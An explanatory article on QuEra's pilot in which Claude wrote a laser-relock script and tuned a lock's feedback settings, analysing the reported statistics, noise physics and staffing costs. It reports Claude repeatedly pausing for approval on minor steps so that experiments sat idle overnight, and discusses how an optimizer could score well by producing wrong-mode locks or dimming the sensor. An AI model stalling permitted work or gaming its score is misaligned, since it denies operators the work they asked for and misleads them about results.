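When a QuEra laser locks to the wrong mode, it is undamaged and every setting is within its bounds, but the light is useless for controlling atoms. A safety limit won't catch this, so the recovery program has to check the wavelength. No atoms depended on the laser in the testbed, so sweeping a filter for an experiment was harmless. The same sweep during a customer's computation would spoil the result. A machine in service therefore needs rules about when a program may act, as well as bounds on what it may set.

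*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends approving a procedure and a materials budget in advance, and requiring a person's consent for significant departures from either. This suits a fixed recovery program better than an exploring agent, because engineers can read the program beforehand and see everything it might do.

### Existing standards, and the wait for a public specification

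Laboratories had common standards for connecting instruments before MHS. SiLA 2, an open standard from 2018, lets software find instruments on a network and read descriptions of their functions. Its developers maintain versions for Python, C#, C++, Rust and Java. OPC UA LADS, from January 2024, adapts a standard for industrial machinery to laboratory devices. It is free to adopt and can represent details such as calibration status.

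Both were designed mainly for conventional workflow software, which can branch on a measurement but only chooses from actions that someone has fixed in advance. An agent invents new steps, so it needs to know a device's physical properties as well as the commands it accepts. noze sees the main novelty of MHS as its device descriptions, which are written for a model to read and include physical constraints and safety limits.

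The developers of a competing protocol for agents make a similar point about SiLA 2. According to the summary of their arguments in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, they say that SiLA 2 can't attach physical safety limits to individual functions or reserve an instrument for one user. They have their own product to promote, though, and nobody has published a test in which the same agent does the same job through MHS and through an older standard.

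Anthropic notes that many developers already use Claude to write code for individual instruments without MHS. QuEra has not reported how long its laser work would have taken that way either, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to MHS and how much to Claude and a testbed it could use all night.

Outsiders can't yet try MHS. On 29 August 2026, noze found no official repository, license, written security model or test suite for checking whether a driver complies with the standard. There was still no sign of a public release in early December. Access to the preview is by application, and Amazon is giving participants a private version of its supporting software. Anthropic has promised to make MHS open source and to publish its safety findings from the preview at the same time, but gave no date.

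Anthropic released MCP as an open protocol and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, as ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'* reports. It might do the same with the layer that enforces the lasers' limits, so that buyers of QuEra's machines wouldn't have to depend on one AI company for it.

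## How Claude wrote the recovery program, and how it was tested

Before QuEra connected Claude to the laser, the company had tried to automate the harder recoveries with an ordinary program. Four people wrote it: a laser-systems engineer who understood why the lock fails, a software engineer, an algorithms specialist and a tester. Their script copied, step for step, what a specialist does at the bench. It worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, according to noze, which draws on an account QuEra wrote for Anthropic's announcement.

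That result isn't unusually poor, since the conventional program that relocked a similar laser in the 2023 neutral-atom processor succeeded in about 70% of its attempts. Repeating QuEra's script after each failure would have brought the average recovery time to 150/0.58 ≈ 260 seconds, slightly less than an expert needs, if every attempt had the same chance of success. But a script that fails on a particular fault is likely to fail on it again, because it repeats the same steps.

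A fixed sequence only works if the laser is in the state it was written for. For example, a script might turn the birefringent filter by a set amount to move the laser off a wrong mode. The turn needed varies, so sometimes the laser stays on that mode, and every later step starts from the wrong state. A fixed sequence also makes unnecessary movements. If someone has only blocked the beam briefly, the laser is still on the right mode, and turning the filter wastes time and could knock it off that mode.

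Programmers can add a special case for each fault they think of, but the cases multiply. If the laser could fall into any of ten neighbouring modes while any one of five settings is out of date, there are 50 combinations to write and test.

Accounts differ on how long the script took to develop. QuEra's press release and technical account give two to three weeks. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that the version on Anthropic's site gives several months. Four people working full-time would put in 8 to 12 person-weeks over two to three weeks, or about 50 over three months. Perhaps the shorter figure counts working time and the longer one calendar time. Any estimate of the labour Claude saved depends on which figure is right.

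### The development loop

QuEra then gave Claude the same problem, along with control of the testbed laser. The work ran in a loop with four roles, and a fresh instance of Claude took each one:

1. One instance proposed a way to make recovery faster or more reliable.
2. Another wrote the change into the script.
3. Another ran the script on the laser and logged every step.
4. The last one read the log and decided what to change next.

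As an invented example, the first instance might propose that the script leave the filter alone when the wavelength hasn't changed. The second adds that condition, and the third tries the new version on 20 blocked beams. The fourth finds that 19 recoveries were much faster, but in the other, the script read the wavemeter before its display had updated and acted on an old value. The next pass tests a short wait before the reading.

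A fresh instance starts without the earlier conversation and has only what it is given, such as the script and the latest log. This may help it judge a change on its results, since it didn't propose the change. But all four instances were the same model, with the same misconceptions about lasers, so assigning them different roles didn't provide the four kinds of expertise that QuEra's original team had.

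The loop ran for hundreds of passes, including overnight with nobody present. At first, slow recovery must have limited how much Claude could try. A 12-hour night has room for at most 288 attempts of 150 seconds each, but 7,200 attempts of six seconds each. Each gain in speed therefore gave Claude more data for the next change. Claude needed the data most towards the end, because failures show where the program needs work, and a program that works 96% of the time fails only once in 25 attempts.

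According to noze, recovery by morning took about six seconds and succeeded 96% of the time in a development run. QuEra says the pilot took weeks to bring up, and Claude seems to have started from the specialists' script, since noze describes Claude's main improvement as a rewrite of their linear sequence. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude did weeks of expert work in one night.

### From a fixed sequence to a decision tree

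Claude turned that sequence into a decision tree, a program that reads the instruments, then chooses its steps based on the readings. If the frequency has barely moved, the program adjusts only one or two of the laser's controls, because most of them would make no difference.

A condition in such a tree can cover many faults. For example, "more than 25 gigahertz off target" applies to every large hop, whichever mode the laser has landed on, so the programmer doesn't have to list the modes.

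QuEra hasn't published the program. The table shows how a tree of this kind could sort the disturbances the company mentions. It uses the frequency ranges of the SolsTiS laser and the 10-centimetre cavity from the earlier examples.

| Light through the cavity | Wavelength | Likely disturbance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On target | Blocked beam or vibration | Sweep the piezo and switch the feedback back on |
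| Appears during a sweep, but the lock doesn't hold | On target | Electrical noise has upset the feedback settings | Restore the saved settings, then relock |
| None | Off by a few gigahertz | Small hop | Shift the piezo while the etalon follows |
| None | Off by 70 gigahertz or more | Large hop | Turn the filter, then adjust the etalon and piezo |
| Bright | Off by 1.5 gigahertz or a multiple of it | Lock to a wrong resonance | Release the lock, shift the laser and relock |

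The 2023 program had no equivalent of the second row.

Now suppose that someone bumps the table and an 800-nanometre laser hops to another peak of its etalon. The program could recover it like this:

1. The light behind the reference cavity disappears. The program registers that the lock is lost, but has no information about the cause.
2. It reads the wavemeter, which shows 800.3 nanometres. The laser is about 140 gigahertz from its target, far beyond the piezo's range, so the program takes the branch for large hops.
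3. It turns the filter towards the target while reading the wavelength. For a while nothing changes. Then the filter passes the threshold and the wavelength jumps, and the program quickly turns the filter part of the way back so that the laser doesn't jump again.
4. It adjusts the etalon, sweeps the piezo until light comes through the cavity, and switches on the feedback.
5. It checks the result. The cavity signal is steady, but the wavemeter shows 799.9968 nanometres, so the laser has locked one resonance too high. The program releases the lock, lowers the frequency by 1.5 gigahertz and tries again.
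6. The cavity signal is steady and the wavemeter shows 800.0000 nanometres. The program reports success.

In the third step, the program doesn't need to know the threshold in advance, as a fixed sequence would, because it can detect when the laser has crossed it.

QuEra's program reports success only if the cavity signal confirms a lock and the absolute wavelength matches the target. Both checks are needed because a laser can lock at the wrong wavelength, as in step 5, or be close to its target wavelength without being locked.

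A lock on one of the cavity's other spatial patterns is harder to detect. QuEra doesn't mention a camera like the one in the 2023 processor, so its program would have to identify such a lock from a small difference in wavelength or from dimmer light.

### Seven hundred induced faults

In the main test, the program ran without Claude. The test included 100 timed trials for each of seven classes of disturbance on QuEra's testbed, and the program had to work out what had happened from the instrument readings. It recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%.

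Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the fault left the wavelength unchanged. The hardest faults, in which the laser had hopped to a distant wavelength, took roughly 10 to 14 seconds to fix, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. Hard faults probably take longer partly because the coarse elements take longer to move than the piezo.

Other systems have recovered from the easy faults faster. The portable laser of Jiao and colleagues typically needed about a second. Red Pitaya's *Autonomous Sub-100ms Laser Relocking in Trapped-Ion Quantum Experiments* (2026), a case study from a maker of programmable electronics boards, describes a system at ETH Zurich that generates its sweeps on a reprogrammable chip and relocks in less than a tenth of a second. QuEra's program is slower, but it also recovers from large mode hops, which a piezo sweep can't do.

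The program did better in this test than in the development run, when it succeeded in 96% of attempts. A program would usually do worse in testing, because developers choose the version that happened to do best in development. Luck probably doesn't explain the difference unless the development run was short. At a failure rate of 0.7%, a run of 100 attempts would include four or more failures less than 1% of the time. Claude may have improved the program between the two runs, or the mix of faults may have been different.

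noze calls the test blind, but this doesn't mean that the faults were of new kinds. According to its summary, they came from the same randomized set that Claude had used in development. The test therefore measures how reliably the program handles kinds of fault that Claude had already worked on. It can't show how the program would cope with a kind that Claude had never met, which was the weakness of the earlier script.

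It is also unclear whether that script's 58% score came from the same set. Even so, the drop in the failure rate from 42% to 0.7% is too large for a somewhat easier test to explain.

### What 695 out of 700 can support

If the 700 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 98.3% to 99.7%. They probably weren't independent, though, because QuEra traced all five failures to one unspecified condition of the rig, not to the program's logic.

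If that condition arose once and lasted for several trials, the five failures came from a single event, which is little evidence of how often such events happen. One event is statistically compatible with an average of up to about 5.6 in a test of this length. If each event caused five failures, 28 of the 700 trials would fail, and the success rate would be 96%. The true success rate could also be higher than 99.3% if the condition was a peculiarity of the testbed that QuEra has since fixed.

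Whether the program or the rig is at fault matters little to someone operating a quantum computer, because the laser is off target either way. But QuEra says that after each miss, the lock was back before the next trial. The misses were only delays if the program restored the lock by trying again, but they were real failures if a person or the test software reset the laser.

The average also depends on the mix of faults. QuEra ran the same number of trials for each class of fault, but in practice some classes are more common than others. If all five misses belonged to one class, the program would have recovered 95% of those faults and all of the others. On a working machine where that class made up half of the faults, the overall success rate would then be 97.5%. QuEra hasn't published the results by class.

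A false report of success would be worse than a miss. A computer that resumes work with a laser on the wrong mode wastes every run until someone notices, while a program that reports its failure can at least call for help. QuEra found no false successes. When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

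For 700 trials, this limit is about 0.4%. But many of the trials gave the program little chance to make this mistake, since a laser whose beam was blocked for a moment is usually still on the right mode. If only two of the seven classes involved mode hops, 200 trials would be relevant and the limit would rise to 1.5%. The number of times the program caught and corrected a wrong lock would be more informative, but QuEra hasn't given it.

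### Forty-three hops that nobody planned

QuEra deliberately set up the testbed in a working laboratory where people walked past. During the weeks-long pilot, the laser hopped modes on its own 43 times and recovered automatically every time.

Nobody selected these faults or caused them for a test, so in that respect they are better evidence than the 700 trials, but there are far fewer of them. With n = 43, the formula gives a failure rate of up to about 7%, ten times the rate in the main test. The hops may also have had much in common. If 30 of them came from people bumping the same table, those 30 would provide little evidence about other causes.

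It also isn't certain that the finished program handled all 43 hops, because they were spread over the pilot, while Claude was still developing the software. QuEra's press release credits "the AI agent" with recovering the laser every time, which could mean Claude itself, an early draft of the program or the final version. If the final version was used on only 20 of the hops and recovered the laser each time, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

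Both sets of results come from a single laser setup. Another laser of the same model has its own alignment and thresholds, and may be connected to a different cavity. A program that measures the threshold should adapt to some of these differences, but any fixed speeds or limits in its code might need adjusting. QuEra also doesn't report testing combined faults, such as a bump that both makes the laser hop and shifts a mirror.

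### What the engineers did

According to QuEra, its engineers set the scope of the work, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. The loop ran for hundreds of passes overnight with nobody there, so the engineers must have reviewed that work later, or in larger stages, rather than approving each pass in advance.

Perhaps their most important contribution was the definition of proof, which required the laser to be at the correct wavelength. A development loop keeps whatever improves its score. If success had meant only that light was coming through the cavity, the fastest program would have been one that locked to the nearest resonance, even if it was the wrong one. Claude could then have spent the night making the program better at producing wrong-mode locks.

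QuEra says that Evgeny Ostroumov, who led the laser side of the project, more than once stopped Claude from pursuing ideas that "looked right and were not". QuEra gives no examples, but his role suggests that the instances of Claude didn't reliably correct one another's misunderstandings, and that the project needed someone who knew the physical laser.

QuEra claims that any laboratory could now build such a controller in the same way. But QuEra had a specialist who could recognize a mistaken idea, colleagues who had already written a recovery script, and a spare laser to experiment on. A group without these might get a worse program from the same model, and might not notice.

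### Hardware faults and nights spent waiting

Claude couldn't diagnose physical faults in the equipment. According to noze, QuEra says this was because Claude understood the rig through its software and not as a physical object.

If the green pump beam moved slightly out of line, the laser's internal lock would become less robust. Claude would see locks failing more often and might try one setting after another to compensate, whereas a specialist could inspect the beam and realign a mirror. Anthropic acknowledges more generally that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, and that its physical and spatial reasoning still needs expert oversight.

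The finished program can't repair a misaligned beam or a worn-out part. It can only try the recoveries in its code and report if those fail. Specialists will still have to fix hardware faults, though they may be able to start with a log of what the program tried.

Claude also slowed the work by often stopping to ask for confirmation before doing anything it considered even slightly risky. Some experiments sat paused all night because nobody was there to answer. At six seconds per attempt, a 12-hour pause means up to 7,200 fewer attempts. QuEra accepted this, saying that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough".

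Requiring approval for movements seems reasonable for $700,000 worth of hardware, because the limits in MHS could block only settings that people already knew were dangerous, and they might have missed some. Still, *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* warns that asking for approval of every routine step can lead people to approve by reflex, so that the requests no longer protect anything. Approving some movements in advance, within tighter ranges than the hardware's own limits, would reduce the waiting.

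### A program that runs without a model

Claude wrote the recovery program but takes no part in running it. The program is a deterministic Python script that pauses only where its developers added pauses, so when a customer's laser fails at 2 am, recovery can begin without waiting until morning for someone's approval.

The main test measured the script in this form, so its result applies to the software QuEra intends to use. If a model made the decisions during each recovery, every new version of the model would need a new test. In another post about its use of AI in engineering, QuEra writes that its systems depend on every element behaving the same way across millions or billions of operations. A fixed script suits that requirement much better than a language model does.

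The script can also run without a connection to Anthropic, which could be useful at a national laboratory that doesn't allow its equipment to contact outside servers. Failed recoveries are easier to investigate too, because engineers can follow the log through the code, find the condition that made the program take the wrong branch, and correct it.

noze sees the same approach in all of the MHS pilots it examined. The agent does the expensive reasoning once, during development, and leaves behind something that people can read and keep under version control.

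However, the script doesn't learn. Claude gave it more and broader branches than the specialists had time to write, but it is still a fixed program. It will fail on any fault whose readings fit none of its conditions, however often that fault recurs. A limit that was right during the pilot may also become wrong as a laser ages or when someone replaces a part.

QuEra would then have to return to the testbed, have Claude or an engineer revise the script, and test it again. The new program is fast enough that QuEra could repeat the whole test overnight after each revision. Even if every recovery took 14 seconds, 700 of them would take less than three hours, not counting the time needed to cause the faults. The earlier script took 150 seconds per recovery, so 700 would have taken 29 hours. QuEra would also need to run at least a shorter test on each laser in a customer's machine.

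## How Claude tuned a working lock

A laser can be locked to the right resonance and still be too noisy for good quantum gates. The noise depends largely on the laser's feedback settings. The lock on QuEra's testbed has twelve such settings, which a specialist used to adjust by hand. After the recovery work, QuEra had Claude search for better values.

### What the settings do

Suppose a temperature change pushes the laser 100 kilohertz off target. If the proportional part of the controller corrects nine kilohertz for each kilohertz of error that remains, the laser settles 10 kilohertz off target, because the controller produces the 90-kilohertz correction only while that 10-kilohertz error remains. A stronger proportional setting reduces the remaining error but can't eliminate it.

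The integral part, which acts on the accumulated error, removes the remaining error because its correction keeps growing until none is left. The derivative part, which acts on the error's rate of change, can slow a laser that is returning quickly to its target before it overshoots.

Wang, Subhankar and Britton (2024), in *A practical guide to feedback control for Pound-Drever-Hall laser linewidth narrowing*, write the controller's response to a jitter that repeats f times a second as

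$$K = K_P\left[1 + j\left(\frac{f}{f_D} - \frac{f_I}{f}\right)\right]$$

Here f is the rate of the jitter, not the frequency of the light. K_P sets the overall strength. The integral part is stronger than the proportional part at rates below f_I, and the derivative part is stronger than the proportional part at rates above f_D. The symbol j stands for a shift of a quarter of a period, which makes the integral part's corrections late and the derivative part's early. A strong integral part therefore suits slow drift but adds delay. A derivative part offsets some delay but also amplifies fast electrical noise.

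The controller is only one part of the loop. The light sensor, the cables and the actuators each add a response of their own, and multiplying all of them gives the loop gain, G. If S_free is the noise power of the laser without feedback at some jitter rate, the power with feedback is

$$S_{\text{locked}} = \frac{S_{\text{free}}}{|1+G|^2}$$

G has a size and a delay, and both matter:

| Correction at one jitter rate | G | Noise power |
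|---|---|---|
| Nine times the remaining error, on time | 9 | Falls 100-fold |
| Equal to the error, a third of a period late | size 1, −120° | Unchanged |
| Equal to the error, five-twelfths of a period late | size 1, −150° | Rises 3.7-fold |
| Slightly less than the error, half a period late | −0.8 | Rises 25-fold |

Feedback adds noise wherever |1+G| is below 1. Every real loop has such a region, because corrections lag further in phase as the jitter gets faster. Ten metres of cable alone delays a correction by 18 degrees at one megahertz. The resulting hump in the noise spectrum is called the servo bump. Raising the gain reduces the laser's noise at low frequencies but usually makes the bump taller, so Wang and colleagues treat tuning as a trade-off between noise in different parts of the spectrum.

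One way to choose the settings is the Ziegler-Nichols method. An engineer turns up the gain until the loop starts to oscillate, then calculates the three settings from that gain and the period of the oscillation. Wang and colleagues think the resulting settings are usually not optimal. Tuning is harder with several actuators, because a fast loop has to suppress the servo bump of the slow one, so the best settings for each loop depend on the other's. Piezos also have mechanical resonances, which differ from one mount to the next.

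Trying every combination of ten values for each of twelve settings would mean a trillion trials, which would take about 160,000 years at five seconds each. A run of 12,500 trials could cover a grid with only two values per setting. Someone also has to decide which noise matters most before any combination can be called best, and that depends on the atoms.

### From laser noise to gate errors

A laser drives an atom back and forth between 0 and 1 at a rate called the Rabi frequency. Jitter in the laser's phase at the same rate pushes the atom in step with this swing, so small errors add up instead of cancelling. For this reason, Yan and colleagues describe phase noise near the Rabi frequency as especially harmful. Much faster jitter mostly averages out. Much slower jitter acts like a constant offset during a single gate, but it limits how long the laser can stay in step with a qubit in superposition.

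For a sequence of pulses that leaves the atom about halfway between its two states, Yan and colleagues give the variance of the result as

$$\sigma^2 = \pi^2\int_0^\infty S_\nu(f)\,|R(f)|^2\,df$$

Here S_ν(f) is the laser's frequency noise at each jitter rate, and R(f) is how sensitive that pulse sequence is to noise at that rate. So two lasers with the same total noise can cause very different errors.

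At its highest Rabi frequency, Aquila drives an atom through about 2.5 million oscillations a second. Practical feedback loops can't correct noise faster than a few megahertz, so the servo bump can land close to the Rabi frequency, where noise harms the atoms most. One remedy is to pass the light through a narrow cavity, which blocks fast jitter. Yan and colleagues note that filtering the Rydberg lasers this way was important in getting two-qubit gates above 95% fidelity, but the cavity's mirrors can't handle much power.

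After carefully shaping the noise in their own laser, they used it to run single-qubit gates on 3,000 strontium atoms at once, with an average fidelity of 99.964%. Laser noise had helped to keep earlier optical qubits of this kind below 99.9%. But they drove the atoms thousands of times more slowly than Aquila does, so the noise that affected their gates was at much lower frequencies.

### The search

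According to QuEra's technical account, Claude recomputed the full noise spectrum after each change to the settings. If a change made the laser lose its lock, Claude restored the earlier values. It made about 12,500 evaluations without a mode hop, and the residual noise fell by a factor of five.

The full spectrum matters because total noise can fall even as noise at some frequencies rises. A higher gain might halve the noise below 50 kilohertz but raise a narrow peak at 220 kilohertz. The total would fall, so a search based only on the total would keep the change, even if the peak was what disturbed the atoms.

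Quieter settings should also make the lock last longer, since a small disturbance can break the lock when the loop is close to oscillation. QuEra left the laser running for about 19 hours with the new settings, and it never lost its lock. At the rate before the campaign, 1.6 drops an hour, it would have lost it about 30 times. If drops were independent, the chance of a clean run at that rate would be roughly one in ten trillion. The drops may well have come in clusters, which would make a clean run more likely, but luck is still a poor explanation.

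The run is too short to show how rare drops have become. A laser that failed every six hours on average would still run for 19 hours without a drop about one time in 20. The drop rate before the tuning was also high. The similar laser in the 2023 neutral-atom processor, which used conventional electronics and no AI, lost its lock only every few days. Claude probably started with a rather poor lock, which is easier to improve than a good one.

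### Why the loop's own signal can mislead

During tuning, the error signal that the loop already produces can make a lock look better than it is, because it is an in-loop measurement. The sensor adds its own noise, and the loop responds to it as if the laser had moved. With a high gain, the loop forces the error signal towards zero by making the laser follow the sensor's noise.

A small calculation shows how far the two can part. Let the free laser have a noise power of 100 and the sensor a noise power of 1, in the same units. The relation that Wang and colleagues give then has a second term for the sensor:

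$$S_{\text{laser}} = \frac{100}{|1+G|^2} + \frac{|G|^2}{|1+G|^2}\times 1$$

Raising the gain from 9 to 99 cuts the noise measured in the error signal by a factor of 100, from 1.0 to 0.01, but cuts the laser's true noise only from 1.8 to 1.0. The loop itself adds nearly all of the noise that remains.

An optimizer can improve the number it is given without improving the lock. For example, an error signal in millivolts also shrinks when less light reaches the sensor, so a search that could reduce the light would get a better score that way. The fivefold figure therefore needed a check from outside the loop.

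### The comparison with a specialist

noze reports that the specialist retuned the same laser from scratch, by the specialist's own method and without seeing Claude's result. Both sets of settings then went to a phase noise analyser, an instrument that neither the feedback nor the search could influence.

QuEra found that Claude's settings and the manual tune performed equally across most of the band. But the manual tune had left a resonance near 220 kilohertz, which Claude's settings suppressed about a thousandfold. One measure of the overall linewidth, the spread of the laser's frequency, fell from 58 to 21 kilohertz.

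The thousandfold reduction in noise doesn't necessarily mean that the new settings added much control. If the manual settings happened to give a G of −0.97 at that rate, the feedback itself would have raised the noise there about 1,100-fold, and moving G away from −1 would be enough to remove the peak. A mechanical resonance in the piezo mount is another possible explanation, and the two can occur together.

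The linewidth figure probably reflects the same peak. If it sums noise power over the band, as such figures often do, a peak worth 54 kilohertz on its own would explain the whole difference between 58 and 21 kilohertz, since 58² − 54² is close to 21². Wang and colleagues warn that a single linewidth number can be quite misleading. The 21 kilohertz also can't be compared directly with the one-kilohertz tolerance that QuEra gives for lasers driving logical qubits, because that tolerance is how far the laser may stray from its target, while a linewidth can include fast jitter that partly averages out for the atoms.

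The missing peak's effect on an atom would depend on how long the operation takes. At Aquila's fastest drive, a flip from 0 to 1 takes 0.2 microseconds, during which a 220-kilohertz jitter completes only about 4% of a cycle. The jitter would act like a small constant offset and do little harm to the flip. With a drive ten times slower, the peak would lie close to the Rabi frequency, where noise does the most damage. It could also disturb a qubit that spends several microseconds in superposition.

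The opening summary of QuEra's press release says Claude held the laser system "steadier than a specialist's manual tune", but further down the release says the settings "matched" the specialist's and corrected a flaw. The second description is more accurate, since "steadier" is true only of the linewidth figure and one narrow part of the spectrum. The soak test doesn't show that Claude's settings were steadier than the specialist's either, because it compared them with the lock as it was before the campaign. The specialist's fresh tune might also have held for 19 hours.

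If a specialist starting afresh could get equally low noise over most of the band, a good part of the fivefold cut was available to anyone with the skill and time for a careful retune. The comparison involved only one specialist and one laser. Another specialist might have spotted the resonance, especially with the analyser's spectrum on the screen while tuning.

Finding such a flaw is still useful. The University of Colorado Boulder's article on Jun Ye's laser describes a noise spike on a laser that had seemed to be running correctly. Researchers there trust measurements made by the atoms most, because light picks up more noise on its way from the laser to the atoms, and a bench instrument can't detect that noise. Yan and colleagues used their atoms as a spectrum analyser, with a pulse sequence that responds to one narrow band of noise at a time. QuEra's analyser showed that the light was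 quieter, but it didn't show that any gate made fewer errors.

### A second wavelength, and figures that don't match

QuEra then moved the laser to a second operating wavelength and let Claude tune it overnight with nobody present. The old settings wouldn't carry over directly because mirrors reflect differently at another wavelength, which changes the width of the cavity's resonance and therefore the size of the error signal for a given error. Claude worked out the settings from scratch in one run, and QuEra says the lock became about ten times quieter.

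QuEra credits the speed to the safety practices and measurements from the first campaign, which took weeks. The second night therefore shows how quickly the method transfers once it has been developed. A laboratory starting without the tools or experience should expect a timeline closer to that of the first campaign.

The published numbers for tuning differ:

| Account | Improvement | Trials | Duration |
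|---|---|---|---|
| QuEra, first wavelength | Residual noise cut fivefold | About 12,500 evaluations | Weeks |
| QuEra, second wavelength | About ten times quieter | Not stated | One night |
| noze, wavelength not named | Error signal cut from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts | 363 experiments | 16 unattended hours |

noze's figures look like the second wavelength, with the same tenfold gain and the same single unattended run. But the 15.7 millivolts came from a specialist's tune, and it isn't obvious why one would have existed at a wavelength that Claude set up from scratch. noze also places the comparison on the phase noise analyser directly after this run, while QuEra's press release puts that comparison before the move to the second wavelength.

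*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* suggests another explanation, that the two figures measure different quantities. The tenfold improvement is in the feedback loop's root-mean-square error, which is measured inside the loop, and the fivefold improvement is in residual frequency noise. Both could then describe the same campaign. The calculation above suggests that the error signal should shrink more than the laser's true noise.

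The trial counts are consistent with both readings. If each of the 363 experiments contained about 34 evaluations, 12,500 evaluations would fit into 16 hours at one every 4.6 seconds. If an experiment and an evaluation are the same thing, the pace was one every 2.6 minutes, and 12,500 would have taken about 23 days, which agrees with QuEra's "weeks". Without the logs, it is safest to quote each figure with the quantity it measures and not to multiply or average them.

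### What a language model adds to automatic tuning

Programs have long been able to search for good settings. Bayesian optimization is the method best suited to slow or costly experiments. The program tries a few combinations of settings and fits a statistical model to the results. For every untried combination, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty. The program then tests a combination with a good predicted score or a high uncertainty, updates the model and repeats. Twelve settings and a few hundred trials are well within the method's usual range.

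Simpler search methods also work, at least where failures do little harm. In *Teaching a Drone to Tune Itself*, a personal blog post, Vishwakarma used eight search algorithms, without a language model, to tune a simulated drone's controller, which has the same proportional, integral and derivative gains as the laser lock. A search on real hardware has to be more careful, because a laser that loses its lock needs at least a recovery, while a simulated drone can crash any number of times.

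Laser and quantum engineers have also automated related tasks. *An open source digital servo for atomic, molecular, and optical physics experiments*, by Leibrandt and Heidecker, describes a programmable controller that acquires a lock automatically. It can measure how the parts of the loop respond, so an engineer can calculate good settings instead of searching for them. It also allows more elaborate filters than the usual three terms, so it could have handled a troublesome resonance in ways that QuEra's twelve settings perhaps could not. A 2024 patent application, *Integrated Servo Systems and Apparatuses for Controlling Quantum Computing Operations*, covers feedback systems inside a quantum computer, which another closed loop tunes to reduce noise. The application doesn't show that the design works, but the idea of a quantum computer tuning its own feedback is older than QuEra's pilot.

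The reason to use a language model is that it can do the work around the search. A Bayesian optimizer needs someone to choose the settings, their ranges and a score, and then it improves that score whether or not it was the right one. A language model can use general knowledge of the subject to recognize a sharp peak at 220 kilohertz as a typical resonance, guess which loop is responsible and try the two or three settings most likely to help. It can also write the code that records the spectrum, and change the score if the first one turns out to reward the wrong thing.

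There is some evidence that this kind of knowledge helps. In *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues built a system of language-model agents that learn laboratory knowledge and use it to plan and analyse experiments. They report that it matched expert scientists in quantum calibration, but this doesn't show whether a well-configured optimizer would have done the same at lower cost.

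QuEra's result has the same gap. QuEra has not published the decisive experiment, which would give a Bayesian optimizer the same laser, twelve settings, limits and number of trials, and measure the results with the phase noise analyser. Its search also took 12,500 evaluations, while Bayesian methods usually aim to finish in hundreds. With that many trials, Claude may not have reasoned about each one. MHS lets agents run code files, so Claude could have written an ordinary search program and stepped in only to read the spectra and redirect it. The useful combination may well be a language model that sets up a conventional optimizer and checks what it finds.

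### Tuning still needs the model

Recovery runs on a fixed script, but tuning still involved Claude in the August pilot, and QuEra had announced no change to this by early December 2026. This is partly because recovery is finished once the laser is at the right wavelength and the lock is steady, while tuning has no clear end point, so someone or something has to judge which noise to reduce next and when to stop.

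Once Claude has found the twelve numerical settings, the electronics can use them without it, just as they would use a specialist's. Claude has to retune the lock only when the old settings no longer fit, for instance after a repair or a change of wavelength, or when the laser has aged. Retuning is less urgent than recovering a lost lock, so an operator could schedule it.

QuEra also says that a tune now takes seconds. The search of 363 experiments took 16 hours, so the shorter time presumably applies to restoring or touching up settings that an earlier search has found. If so, much of the routine tuning could also be done by a fixed script that measures the spectrum, compares it with a stored one, adjusts the few settings that usually drift, and alerts someone if a new peak appears. Until QuEra has such a script and has tested it as it tested recovery, a site that allows no outside connections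 would have to tune by hand or run a model on its own computers.

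## Expert hours and lost machine time at customer sites

QuEra says a specialist needs 5 to 10 minutes to recover a laser's lost lock by hand and 15 to 30 minutes to tune one. That is little time for one laser, but the total depends on how many lasers the company looks after, how often they fail, and how far away the specialist is when they do.

### The hours for ten machines

The hours of hand upkeep per month are

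$$H = M \times L \times \frac{f\,t_f + u\,t_u}{60}$$

M is the number of machines and L is the number of lasers in each machine. Each month, a laser has f severe faults, which take t_f minutes each, and u tunes, which take t_u minutes each. A severe fault is one that QuEra's older automatic relocking couldn't fix.

QuEra has published only how long it takes to recover and tune a laser. The rest of this estimate assumes ten machines with twelve lasers each, one severe fault per laser a month, and one tune per laser a week. At 7.5 minutes per fault and 22.5 per tune, the midpoints of QuEra's ranges, the 120 lasers need 15 hours of recovery and 195 hours of tuning a month. That is full-time work for about 1.3 people, and 93% of it is tuning.

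| Change to the assumptions | Recovery (hours a month) | Tuning (hours a month) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 195 | 210 |
| QuEra's shortest times, 5 and 15 minutes | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| QuEra's longest times, 10 and 30 minutes | 20 | 260 | 280 |
| Six lasers per machine | 7.5 | 97.5 | 105 |
| One tune a month | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Ten severe faults per laser a month | 150 | 195 | 345 |

Twelve lasers is a plausible number for a newer machine, but it's a guess. Wurtz and colleagues list six wavelengths for Aquila and mention a "set of lasers" for cooling alone, and QuEra says each generation of machine has more lasers than the last. A trapping laser hardly needs weekly tuning, because its exact frequency matters little. If only four of the twelve lasers need weekly tuning, the time spent on it falls to 65 hours.

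Specialists also spend time commissioning new wavelengths, which QuEra says takes weeks by hand. If each wavelength takes a specialist three full weeks and each of the ten machines gets one new wavelength a year, that adds 100 hours a month. The real figure is probably lower, because machines of the same design use the same wavelengths, so a specialist can set up the second machine starting from the first one's settings. QuEra hasn't said how often it commissions a new wavelength.

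### How often lasers fail

An estimate of one severe fault per laser a month may be too optimistic for titanium-sapphire lasers. The testbed laser had 43 spontaneous mode hops during QuEra's pilot, or about 19 a month if the pilot lasted ten weeks, although that laser was in a busy laboratory. The similar laser in the 2023 neutral-atom processor lost its lock every few days, or roughly ten times a month.

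The testbed's laser lock dropped 1.6 times an hour before Claude tuned it. At that rate, 120 lasers would need about 17,500 hours of manual recovery a month. Machines in service must therefore have far steadier locks or relock automatically nearly every time.

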